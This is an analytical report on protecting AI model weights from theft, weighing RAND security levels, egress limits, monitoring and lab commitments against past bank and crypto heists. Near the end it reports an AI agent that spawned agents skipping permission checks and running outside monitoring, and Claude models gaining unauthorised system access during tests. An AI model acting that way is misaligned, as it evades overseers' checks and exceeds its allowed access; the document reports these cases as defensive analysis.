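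The repeated check would have mattered most in the Bybit theft. A stronger login would not have helped much, because the hackers copied tokens from a developer at Safe, Bybit's wallet supplier, who had already logged in. A 60-second limit would have made each token useful for a minute instead of the 12 hours that Safe allowed, and the hackers needed about two weeks in the account. They might still have succeeded, since a login key gives little protection once an intruder controls the computer it is plugged into.

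Safe could also have restricted the developer's account to the developer's own laptop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* reports that the hackers connected through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. Their connections also carried the signature of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Both were unusual enough to justify refusing the connection or at least asking the developer about it.

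The hackers at Bangladesh Bank used a SWIFT operator's login. If the bank had required a hardware key, a stolen password alone would not have been enough. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the last steps at Binance depended on a token with permission to deploy containers, the packages in which many companies run their software. Programs use such tokens without anyone logging in, so hardware keys do not protect them. A laboratory has to limit how long these tokens last and what they allow.

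### Work computers and vetted software

A locked-down computer runs only programs the company has approved. The company checks new software before approving it, and may wait a few days before accepting a new release in case someone discovers malware in it.

This defence targets the most common first step in the recorded operations. The thefts from Bangladesh Bank, Ronin, Bybit and Binance all seem to have begun with a file that an employee opened or ran. According to Radar Digital, the program that the first Binance engineer downloaded in June was a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing other software. If Binance's engineers had been able to install Homebrew only from the company's own collection, the advertisement would have failed. A one-day wait would also have kept the infected Axios package out of OpenAI's systems, because the malware was available for only about three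 hours.

Engineers run unfamiliar code as part of their work, so a strict approval rule disrupts their work more than an accountant's. A company can reduce the disruption by giving them a separate machine, with no credentials or connection to sensitive systems, for running unchecked code. If the Binance engineer who ran a coding test for a fake recruiter had used such a machine, he would have infected a computer with nothing worth stealing. But he was applying for another job and the interviewer told him to use his work computer, so a written rule might not have been enough. RAND recommends that computers enforce security policies wherever possible, so that companies don't have to rely on employees remembering them.

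From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends frequently comparing all the software that guards the weights with a protected reference copy, to detect any changes. Safe's altered web page was online for about two days before Bybit's staff used it, so even a daily comparison would probably have found it in time. The comparison would not have helped at 3CX, where the official version contained the malware.

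### Suppliers and staff

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the laboratory. It also forbids giving any third-party service access to the weights. These rules are much stricter than the questionnaires that many companies send their suppliers, and the Bybit case suggests they need to be. Safe, the supplier compromised in that case, could have answered a questionnaire well, because it used multi-factor authentication and gave very few people elevated access.

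A stricter reviewer might have objected to the 12-hour sessions, or to one developer's ability to change the page where customers approved payments. Such a review would have reduced the risk but not removed it. Bybit could have removed its dependence on that page by checking its payments on a system that Safe did not control.

Many laboratories cannot avoid relying on suppliers, because they keep their models in cloud companies' data centres. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires weights to be kept in a physically separate setup with a few tightly defined connections, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide this. A laboratory aiming for SL4 would probably need a special arrangement with its cloud company or its own data centre.

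Staff vetting covers background checks before hiring, repeated screening afterwards, and ways for colleagues to report worrying behaviour. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department finding that other people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

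Vetting would have done little against the four thefts, unless an insider helped at Bangladesh Bank. The engineers at Sky Mavis, Safe and Binance were genuine employees whom the hackers deceived, and no background check can identify who will later trust a convincing recruiter. Vetting is more relevant to North Korean IT workers who apply under false names and to thieves such as Linwei Ding. It is worth keeping for these cases, since RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for gaps against another.

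### Fewer people, fewer permissions

Limiting who can reach the weights gives a thief fewer people to target. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Everyone else can only send the model questions and receive answers.

Hackers are less likely to deceive someone when they have fewer employees to target. Suppose they have a 2 per cent chance of deceiving any one employee in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they deceive at least one is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) with 100 employees and 33 per cent with 20.

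The real benefit is probably smaller, because hackers can concentrate on the people who still have access. If the extra attention raised the chance per person to 5 per cent, the risk with 20 people would be 64 per cent. The thefts suggest that hackers do concentrate. Safe's developer was one of a handful of people with elevated access, and the Binance hackers spent months learning which engineers worked on the wallets. A small group is easier to protect and watch closely, but this helps only if the laboratory protects them better than the rest of its staff.

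Permissions also need to expire. The permission that gave Ronin's hackers their fifth signature had not been needed for three months. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out permanent access to the weights and requires access to be renewed periodically. A monthly renewal requirement would have left the hackers with four of the five signatures they needed. They might have found another, but this is the clearest case in the record of a simple rule that would have disrupted a large theft.

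Companies increasingly let AI systems run commands, read code and change settings for their staff. If such a tool has broader permissions than the person using it, an intruder who controls that person's account may gain all of the tool's access. It is safer to give the tool only the permissions of its current user. A company can narrow these further for each task and require a second person to approve anything that affects another employee's machine.

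At Binance, narrower permissions for the internal AI tool would have stopped the hackers from using it to take control of the wallet engineers' machines on 20 October. The hackers would still have had access to the first computer and could have looked for another route. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat the AI systems themselves as a new kind of insider threat, because a misaligned model might misuse its access without a hacker's help. Narrow permissions reduce both risks, and AI laboratories probably rely on internal AI tools at least as heavily as exchanges do.

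### Approval by several people

Under multi-party authorisation, the system carries out an action one person proposes only after others approve it. RAND recommends that, from SL3 upwards, at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that no emergency feature or alternative path lets anyone skip the approval. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would also have to approve each full copy of the weights.

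This control suits weights better than an exchange's everyday payments, which, as Donnelly notes, customers expect quickly. Laboratories need a full copy of a model much less often, for example when they open a new data centre, so they could tolerate a delay of some hours for each copy. But the servers that run the model read the weights constantly, and nobody can approve each reading, so the approval has to cover changes to the servers' software instead. If Binance had required a second engineer to approve new software with access to its signing service, the token the hackers stole would not have been enough.

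The Bybit theft shows how such approval can fail. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes the central trick as manipulating what users saw rather than what they signed. Extra approvers would not have helped, because they would have read the same altered web page.

Approvers therefore need an independent view of what they are approving. An exchange could give them a separate device, with software from a different supplier, that translates the actual instruction into plain language. At a laboratory, a reviewer could read a proposed change on a system that the proposer's computer cannot alter, and the servers could run only software that exactly matches the version the reviewer approved.

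RAND also recommends that whole systems have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It counts a layer as independent only if it would remain secure after all the others had failed. By that standard, Bybit's approvers were a single layer, because the same web page could mislead them all. The five Ronin validators that attackers could reach through one company's network were also a single layer.

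An independent view of a request helps only if approvers compare it with the first one, which is hard to keep doing when nearly every request is legitimate. The second system also needs its own protection. Even when the view shows code accurately, a harmful change is not easy to recognise, because reviewing software is much harder than checking the amount and address of a transfer.

### How much time an egress limit provides

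An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days. The table compares three limits with the time hackers spent on three of the recorded thefts.

| Limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Could leave in 17 days (Bybit) | Could leave in eight weeks (Binance) | Could leave in a year (Bangladesh Bank) |
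|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.2 terabytes | 0.6 terabytes | 3.9 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 1.8 terabytes | 6 terabytes | 39 terabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 18 terabytes | 60 terabytes | 394 terabytes |

A limit of 100 megabits per second would hardly have mattered in any of these cases. At 10 megabits per second, even the Bybit hackers would have had time to copy a terabyte. At 1 megabit per second, only an intruder as patient as the one at Bangladesh Bank could have copied that much, and a three-terabyte model would have taken about nine months.

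The comparison is too favourable to the thieves in one respect, because they spent much of that time working their way towards the money. The Binance hackers reached the wallet engineers' machines only nine days before the theft. The comparison is also too favourable to the laboratory, because the thefts ended when the money moved, and the missing money usually alerted the victim. Nobody knows how long the Binance hackers could have stayed if they had taken nothing that the company would miss. In one case, the Salt Typhoon spies kept their access for more than three years.

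A limit on copying speed works only if the laboratory finds the intruder before the copy is complete. Without detection, the limit lengthens the theft from hours to months, but the thief still gets the whole file. The limit also gives the laboratory more time to detect the theft. A company that takes two months on average to find intruders would be too late to stop a copy that takes 22 hours, but would have a good chance of stopping one that takes 93 days.

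A laboratory can use the same arithmetic to choose a limit. The copying time in days is about 93 times the size in terabytes, divided by the limit in megabits per second. The size should be the amount a thief would find useful, which may be less than the whole file. RAND advises assuming that this amount is at least ten times smaller than the file. For a one-terabyte model, a thief could copy 0.1 terabytes in about nine days at 1 megabit per second. Making that take a year would require a limit of about 0.025 megabits per second.

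RAND's own example is an even stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server on which researchers run their own code. At that rate, releasing 0.1 terabytes would take more than 28 years. (RAND converts this rate to about 100 bits per second, but it is about 110 bytes, or 900 bits.) RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model, although RAND's example of a total limit is 1 per cent of the weights per year. The laboratory would therefore need to enforce a total limit as well as individual quotas.

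RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The two sides may partly have had different systems in mind. If a popular chatbot produced a million tokens a second at four bytes each, its answers alone would use 32 megabits per second, so the whole service could not run under a limit of 1 megabit per second. A storage server that sends out almost nothing could have a very tight limit with little disruption. Research machines fall between the two, and most of the real disagreement is probably about them.

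We cannot settle the question from the thefts. The nearest equivalent for money is a cap on the value that can leave a wallet in an hour.

### Encryption in use and isolated storage

Companies have long encrypted files in storage and in transit. But a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before using them, and an intruder who controls the machine may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area that other programs, and even the machine's administrator, cannot read. The machine's hardware has to prove which program it is running before the machine receives the decryption key, so the laboratory can withhold the key from any program it has not approved.

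RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although they considered it too immature for production use in mid-2024. RAND includes it from SL4 upwards, where RAND no longer trusts software alone at the most critical points.

Preventing the secret itself from leaving protects model weights much better than it protects money. In the Binance theft, the hackers took the money by using the signing service, and Binance found no evidence that its key had leaked. A thief who gains similar access to a model can obtain only its answers, which a paying customer already gets. But anyone who can change the approved program may be able to change what it releases, so confidential computing depends on careful approval of software changes.

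Isolated storage keeps the weights on machines with few or no outside connections. Isolation would have helped at Bangladesh Bank, which had not properly separated its SWIFT computers from the rest of its network. It would also have helped at Ronin if Sky Mavis had kept its four validators on separate networks, because the hackers would have needed several intrusions.

Bybit's cold wallet was isolated too, but isolation protects an asset only while nobody uses it. So RAND makes an exception for production use even at SL5, where it otherwise wants the weights completely cut off from outside networks. A laboratory could isolate an unreleased model much more fully. That would protect the models that rivals have most reason to steal, since they cannot distil them, but it would slow down the researchers still working on them.

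### Monitoring and an automatic stop

Monitoring systems flag unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine or a sudden rise in outgoing data. RAND's SL3 benchmark combines automatic detection with human review of a sample of sensitive activity. The records of this activity must be out of an intruder's reach. A separate record that nobody could edit would have preserved the payment orders that the hackers deleted at Bangladesh Bank. RAND recommends such records from SL2 and hardware protection for them from SL4.

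Starting at SL3, RAND also suggests decoys, such as a false copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, but decoys would cost little, and a decoy might have exposed the Binance hackers, who explored the company's systems for weeks without being noticed.

An alert is much more useful if it triggers an automatic stop. By Greig's figures, only about 6 per cent of the eventual loss had left Binance before its first alert. An immediate, automatic shutdown of the signing service could have saved much of the rest, provided the hackers had not yet gained control of the main Ethereum wallet by other means.

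The stop has to cut off whatever the intruder is using. Binance's suspension of withdrawals did not do this, and the company had to invent a way during the attack. A laboratory would need a tested way to disconnect the machines that hold the weights within seconds. The main drawback is false alarms. One false stop of ten minutes each week would take a service offline for about 0.1 per cent of the time, which a laboratory might accept but its customers might find irritating. The same false alarm on a storage server that customers never use would cause almost no disruption.

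Binance's June discovery shows that detecting an intrusion does not always end the campaign. Replacing the computer and credentials did not remove the hackers' knowledge of the engineer's job and colleagues. A laboratory that finds an intruder near the people who handle its weights should therefore assume that the attacker knows who those people are. It can warn them about approaches from recruiters, tighten controls on their machines and look for related activity elsewhere.

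This lesson also has limits. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, almost six a month up to the theft, so three months of extra vigilance after each one would have meant permanent vigilance. People cannot keep that up, so stronger permanent controls for the employees most at risk would be more realistic. No one outside Binance has confirmed how much the hackers used what they learned in June. The early detection may even have delayed the theft by several months.

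After the theft, Binance said it had introduced tighter device controls, stronger checks on its wallet services and more AI-based detection of unusual behaviour. These measures cover the attackers' entry, the final step and the weeks in between, which suggests the company did not blame a single failure.

### The defences compared

The marks in the following table are judgements based on published accounts, and other analysts could reasonably disagree with some of them. "Stopped" means the defence would probably have made a necessary step fail, although the hackers might have found another way to achieve the same thing. "Slowed" means the hackers would have needed more time or run a greater risk of discovery. The marks for Bybit also cover defences at its supplier, Safe.

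| Defence | Bangladesh Bank | Ronin | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys, short sessions | Slowed: a stolen password would not have been enough | Not stopped: validators signed without a person logging in | Slowed: stolen tokens would have expired quickly | Not stopped: the deployment token needed no login |
| Locked-down computers, vetted software | Stopped: the false CV led to an unapproved program | Slowed: the spyware came inside an ordinary PDF | Stopped: the investment simulator was unvetted code | Stopped: so were the installer and the coding test |
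| Supplier controls | Not applicable: the hackers attacked the bank directly | Not applicable: the hackers attacked Sky Mavis directly | Slowed: a strict review might have found weaknesses at Safe | Not applicable: no supplier is known to have been a way in |
| Staff vetting | Not stopped: the known steps needed no insider | Not stopped: the engineer was deceived | Not stopped: the developer was deceived | Not stopped: both engineers were deceived |
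| Few people and machines with access | Slowed: fewer machines could have reached the SWIFT computer | Stopped: an expired permission would have left four signatures | Not stopped: very few people at Safe had such access | Not stopped: access was already limited |
| Multi-party authorisation | Not stopped: the hackers imitated the bank's approval process | Not stopped: one network led to five validators | Not stopped: all approvers saw the same false page | Stopped: a second person could have refused the hackers' program |
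| Egress limit | Not applicable: payment orders are short messages | Not applicable: two short transactions were enough | Not applicable: one approved instruction was enough | Not applicable: signing requests are tiny |
| Confidential computing | Not applicable: the hackers needed no secret file | Not stopped: they could make the validators sign | Not stopped: the keys never left their devices | Not stopped: the service signed for them |
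| Isolated storage | Slowed: the SWIFT computers would have been harder to reach | Slowed: separate networks would have needed several intrusions | Not stopped: the theft came when staff used the wallet | Not applicable: hot wallets have to stay online |
| Monitoring with an automatic stop | Stopped: the orders were unusual enough to hold | Stopped: the withdrawals were unusually large | Slowed: unfamiliar machines used the developer's account | Slowed: almost $400 million left before the alert |
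| Narrow permissions for AI tools | Not applicable: no such tool | Not applicable: no such tool known | Not applicable: no such tool known | Stopped: the tool led to the wallet engineers' machines |

No single defence would have stopped all four thefts, but each theft would have been stopped by at least one. Vetted software and monitoring have the best marks. The marks make the thefts look easier to stop than they were, because they were given in hindsight, on the assumption that every defence worked as intended and that the hackers did not adapt. The table also covers only thefts that succeeded. Staff vetting has the worst marks partly because the table leaves out the attempts that vetting stopped.

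Egress limits and confidential computing get low marks because they protect large secret files and these thieves were after payments. The argument for using them is based on the size of the weights and on espionage cases such as the Microsoft key, so the marks are not a ranking for laboratories.

### What security costs in research speed

Login keys, expiring permissions and narrower AI tools cost money and cause some irritation, but they barely change how researchers work. Restricting contact with the weights would disrupt their work more. RAND notes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give researchers full access to the weights. None of these would satisfy its SL3 rules, so researchers would have to rebuild the tools or use them in an isolated room.

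RAND says that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. Thiergart, who wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5, said in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She also listed as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running models for customers.

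RAND's experts disagreed most about the most expensive measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. On the higher security levels as a whole, some experts at one extreme thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and some at the other thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Someone who holds either view has little reason to pay for SL5. The case for it is strongest for people who think good defences can make a real difference against a capable state.

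A laboratory considering stricter security has to weigh the research time it would lose against the reduced chance of theft. Suppose the security slows research by 10 per cent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would give a rival the equivalent of six months. Judged only by its lead over that rival, the laboratory gains if the security lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). If the security slows research by only 2 per cent, the reduction needs to be more than 4 points. Both the slowdown and the reduction are guesses at present, and there seems to be no published measurement of either.

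The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do to others with the stolen model, so a laboratory that considers only its own interests will tend to spend too little on security. Thiergart suggests that governments could reward better security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

Better engineering can also reduce the burden of security. RAND argues that well-designed interfaces would let many researchers work with a model without being able to copy it, which would ease the dispute over how many people should have access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements, aims to adapt existing security controls to AI companies' practical needs. It acknowledges that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice.

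The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. According to its abstract, laboratories that want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 therefore have to start now. A laboratory that waited for a confirmed theft of weights before deciding whether the cost was justified would still need years to build the protection.

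## What AI laboratories have in place and what they concede

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop cybercrime syndicates. A state can be a much stronger opponent than a syndicate. Anthropic had conceded in August that its safeguards do not cover the most capable state attackers.

### The December ratings

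Two people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the ratings, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security, went slightly further under her own name, saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, calls the security of frontier AI companies broadly equivalent to SL3. These judgements may rely on much of the same information, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. No comparable rating of Google DeepMind seems to be public.

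Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot see how tightly a laboratory limits outgoing data or who must approve copying the weights. But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so Anthropic's true level could be lower or higher than the rating. Nobody quoted in these accounts puts either company at SL4.

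### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected the weights of its most capable models under its ASL-3 standard, which it described at the time as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, keeps roughly the same boundary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, lists criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers the standard is meant to stop. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are out of scope.

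Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own systems and gains little from disclosing a weakness. It is weaker evidence about other developers, whose systems Anthropic cannot inspect, although the rating of OpenAI is consistent with the claim.

Anthropic lists ten controls, and several address steps in the recorded thefts. Its privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, compared with every 12 hours at Safe, the supplier through which hackers robbed Bybit. Its systems also reject privileged operations from unapproved locations, which might have blocked the commercial VPN those hackers used. Two people have to approve access to the weights, and a bandwidth limit slows any copying.

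Readers cannot easily judge from the list how well these controls work, because Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of the ten. It has good reason to do so, since publishing them could help an attacker. But the details matter, because a bandwidth limit delays a thief by hours or months depending on how strict it is.

Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. It also thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. It acknowledges that its measures against distillation and stricter customer checks make theft more attractive by comparison.

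The last of these pressures is strongest for models that outsiders cannot use at all. Anthropic has an internal system of this kind called Model 2, which it describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, argues that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for still protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 standard.

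### Recent lapses

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but was slow to detect it. The contractors could query Mythos Preview for about two weeks, nearly as long as the Bybit hackers needed for their whole operation. Anthropic says the contractors did not reach any weights.

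In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. An agent that quietly copied files would not have left such an obvious sign, though other controls, such as the bandwidth limit, might have caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on its sensitive machines.

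Anthropic also took a long time to notice that models had internet access they were not supposed to have during security tests. By thezvi's account this happened 141,006 times, and the company discovered it only when incidents at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to a misconfigured third-party test environment. That environment was separate from the systems that hold the weights, so the incident is only indirect evidence about weight security, but the late discovery is a poor sign for a defence that depends on noticing unusual outgoing connections.

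Outsiders have got into OpenAI too. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company with the help of Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Such programmes exist to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a successful break-in is partly a sign that the programme works. The break-in does not show that the researchers could have taken a model's weights, but it involved only three people with a commercial AI model, far fewer than the 100 people in an OC4 operation.

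### Whether the protection covers TraderTraitor

The protection that Anthropic claimed in 2025 excludes TraderTraitor, the North Korean operation blamed for the Bybit and Binance thefts, because the group works for a state. The protection does cover most of the group's methods. Both thefts were within the capabilities of OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to withstand.

Anthropic's 2025 policy would have covered only part of the Binance operation. It covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques, but excluded those that specifically targeted the company. The policy would have covered the advertisement that infected a Binance engineer's computer in June, because it could have reached anyone searching for the same tool, but not the false job interviews in September, which were prepared for one particular engineer. The 2026 wording excludes state attackers who use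 novel zero-day chains, but could be read as covering a state that relies on fake recruiters.

A laboratory cannot choose which of these methods the hackers use, so a forecaster should treat a group like TraderTraitor as only partly covered. A company that fully met SL3 would probably stop any single operation like the recorded thefts. But OpenAI and Anthropic may fall slightly short of that level, and at Binance the hackers came back after a failure. North Korea could very probably assign an OC4 team, whose operation would exceed what either company's rating suggests it can withstand.

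### What the companies promise and who checks

All three leading American laboratories have published plans to increase security as their models become more capable. In this table, the OpenAI entry describes the framework it published in April 2025, and the Google DeepMind entry describes the one it published in September 2025.

| Company | Promise | Attackers covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
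| Anthropic | ASL-3 now; ambitious security research projects before AI greatly speeds up AI development | Mainly non-state attackers now; the best-resourced attackers are the subject of the research | The company; a trust can request an outside review |
| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models with "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate controls | Not tied to a RAND level | An internal safety group, overseen by a committee of the board |
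| Google DeepMind | Security broadly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | The RAND class that matches each level | Internal review bodies |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with the recorded thefts because it uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, which would mean protecting it against most standard operations by leading states. But Google DeepMind also says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both commitments are therefore weakest under intense competition, when a rival would also gain the most from a theft.

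Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to complete significant projects in what it calls "moonshot R&D for security" by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and to look for unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic promises only to do this research, which may not succeed. A second goal, to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, would address the kind of gap that hid the unmonitored agents. Anthropic reports some progress on these goals, but thezvi calls that progress marginal.

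Outside checks on weight security are limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did review one part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's internal version of the report and describes its own assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

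That review concerned the danger that a model might act harmfully on its own, not how well Anthropic protects weights from thieves. If the company thinks RAND's assessment was unfair because RAND lacked access, it could give RAND or another qualified reviewer that access and publish a summary. Until a laboratory does so, forecasters have to rely either on outsiders who cannot see the systems or on the laboratory's own staff, who have an interest in the result.

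### What the law requires

No American state seems to require a particular level of security for weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the subject directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. A company that promised only SL2 protection could therefore comply by delivering SL2.

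The reporting rule in SB 53 has a large gap. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, but the category for theft of weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. A state could steal a model, run it in secret for intelligence work and cause no injury that anyone could trace to the theft. The laboratory might then have no duty under that provision to report the theft, even if it discovered it. A lack of public reports under SB 53 therefore does not show that no one has stolen weights.

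New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could show whether a company's controls exist and work as described, but they would not by themselves force the company to defend against foreign governments.

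The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate" in terms of particular attackers. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

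The code requires each company to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. Companies and regulators could disagree about whether the last group includes state attackers. Anthropic could argue that it has been open about what it cannot yet stop, while a regulator could reply that a company that discusses state attackers in its own report plainly expects them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since August 2026, so it may eventually have to settle the question.

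The code is much stricter than SB 53 about reporting. A company should send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one has been hurt. The reports go to regulators and may stay confidential, so the public could remain unaware of a theft. A theft the company never notices would not be reported at all.

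The companies write much of the detail in their frameworks themselves. METR (2025) published an example of the kind of framework the code calls for, written for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders for each company to fill in. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same template and promise very different levels of protection.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed some further legal duties for developers, who would have to publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of their models. It acknowledged that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. For example, Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in its defences in the August report, but disclosing the gap did not close it.

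### Routes to stronger protection

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to specify what protection against the strongest states would require. Its first version covers the measures that take the longest to put in place, such as new buildings, and leaves many quicker ones for later versions.

The laboratories' security plans depend on what their models can do, which is hard to reconcile with the need to start years ahead. Suppose a model became capable enough in 2027 to require much stronger security. A laboratory that had waited until then to order secure hardware would have to pause its work or continue for a year or more without the protection. Starting early avoids this choice, but the company has to spend the money before it knows when it will need the protection.

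Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the US government to help, arguing that laboratories would benefit from its classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Such help would address a weakness in public estimates, which have the least evidence about state attackers. Intelligence agencies may know which techniques states have used, and a laboratory with that knowledge could spend its money on the right defences.

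The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states. These centres were meant for military and intelligence use, so the standards would not necessarily protect the commercial laboratories where the models are trained. Extending them to those laboratories would raise the problem of security clearances for staff.

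### The dispute over pace

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the laboratories spend too little on security given what they say about the dangers of their models. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement makes economic sense because a laboratory would not bear all the harm that a theft could do.

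Rosen agrees that laboratories need to move faster, but accepts that stronger protection could slow the development of models. Laboratories would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can see. Moving frontier training to newly built, isolated data centres might interrupt it for months or longer.

People who doubt that any company can keep out a determined state can point to suspected breaches of government networks. Hackers linked to China are suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). They allegedly used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks. If such agencies cannot protect their networks, a company with thousands of employees and millions of customers may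 seem unlikely to manage it. The case also weakens the hope that government expertise would solve the problem.

But the breach is only suspected, and "sensitive networks" may be much less secure than the systems that hold an agency's most important secrets. An agency also has to share information among many people, whereas few employees need to read a file of model weights. The comparison therefore shows that a strong state can get into well-protected organisations, but it is weaker evidence that the state could take several terabytes from an isolated store.

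The sceptics' argument is also stronger against SL5 than against SL4, because even the strongest states can mount only a few OC5 operations. A laboratory that reached SL4 would probably stop most OC4 operations, even if it remained vulnerable to the rarer OC5 operations. The attacking state would then have to use its scarcest people and tools, which it might prefer to use elsewhere. Security can therefore be worth buying even if a state could still defeat it, provided that doing so would tie up enough of those people and tools.

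The cost also depends on the model, since an unreleased one is much easier to isolate than a public chatbot. The case for paying for SL4 protection soon is therefore strongest for a system like Anthropic's Model 2.
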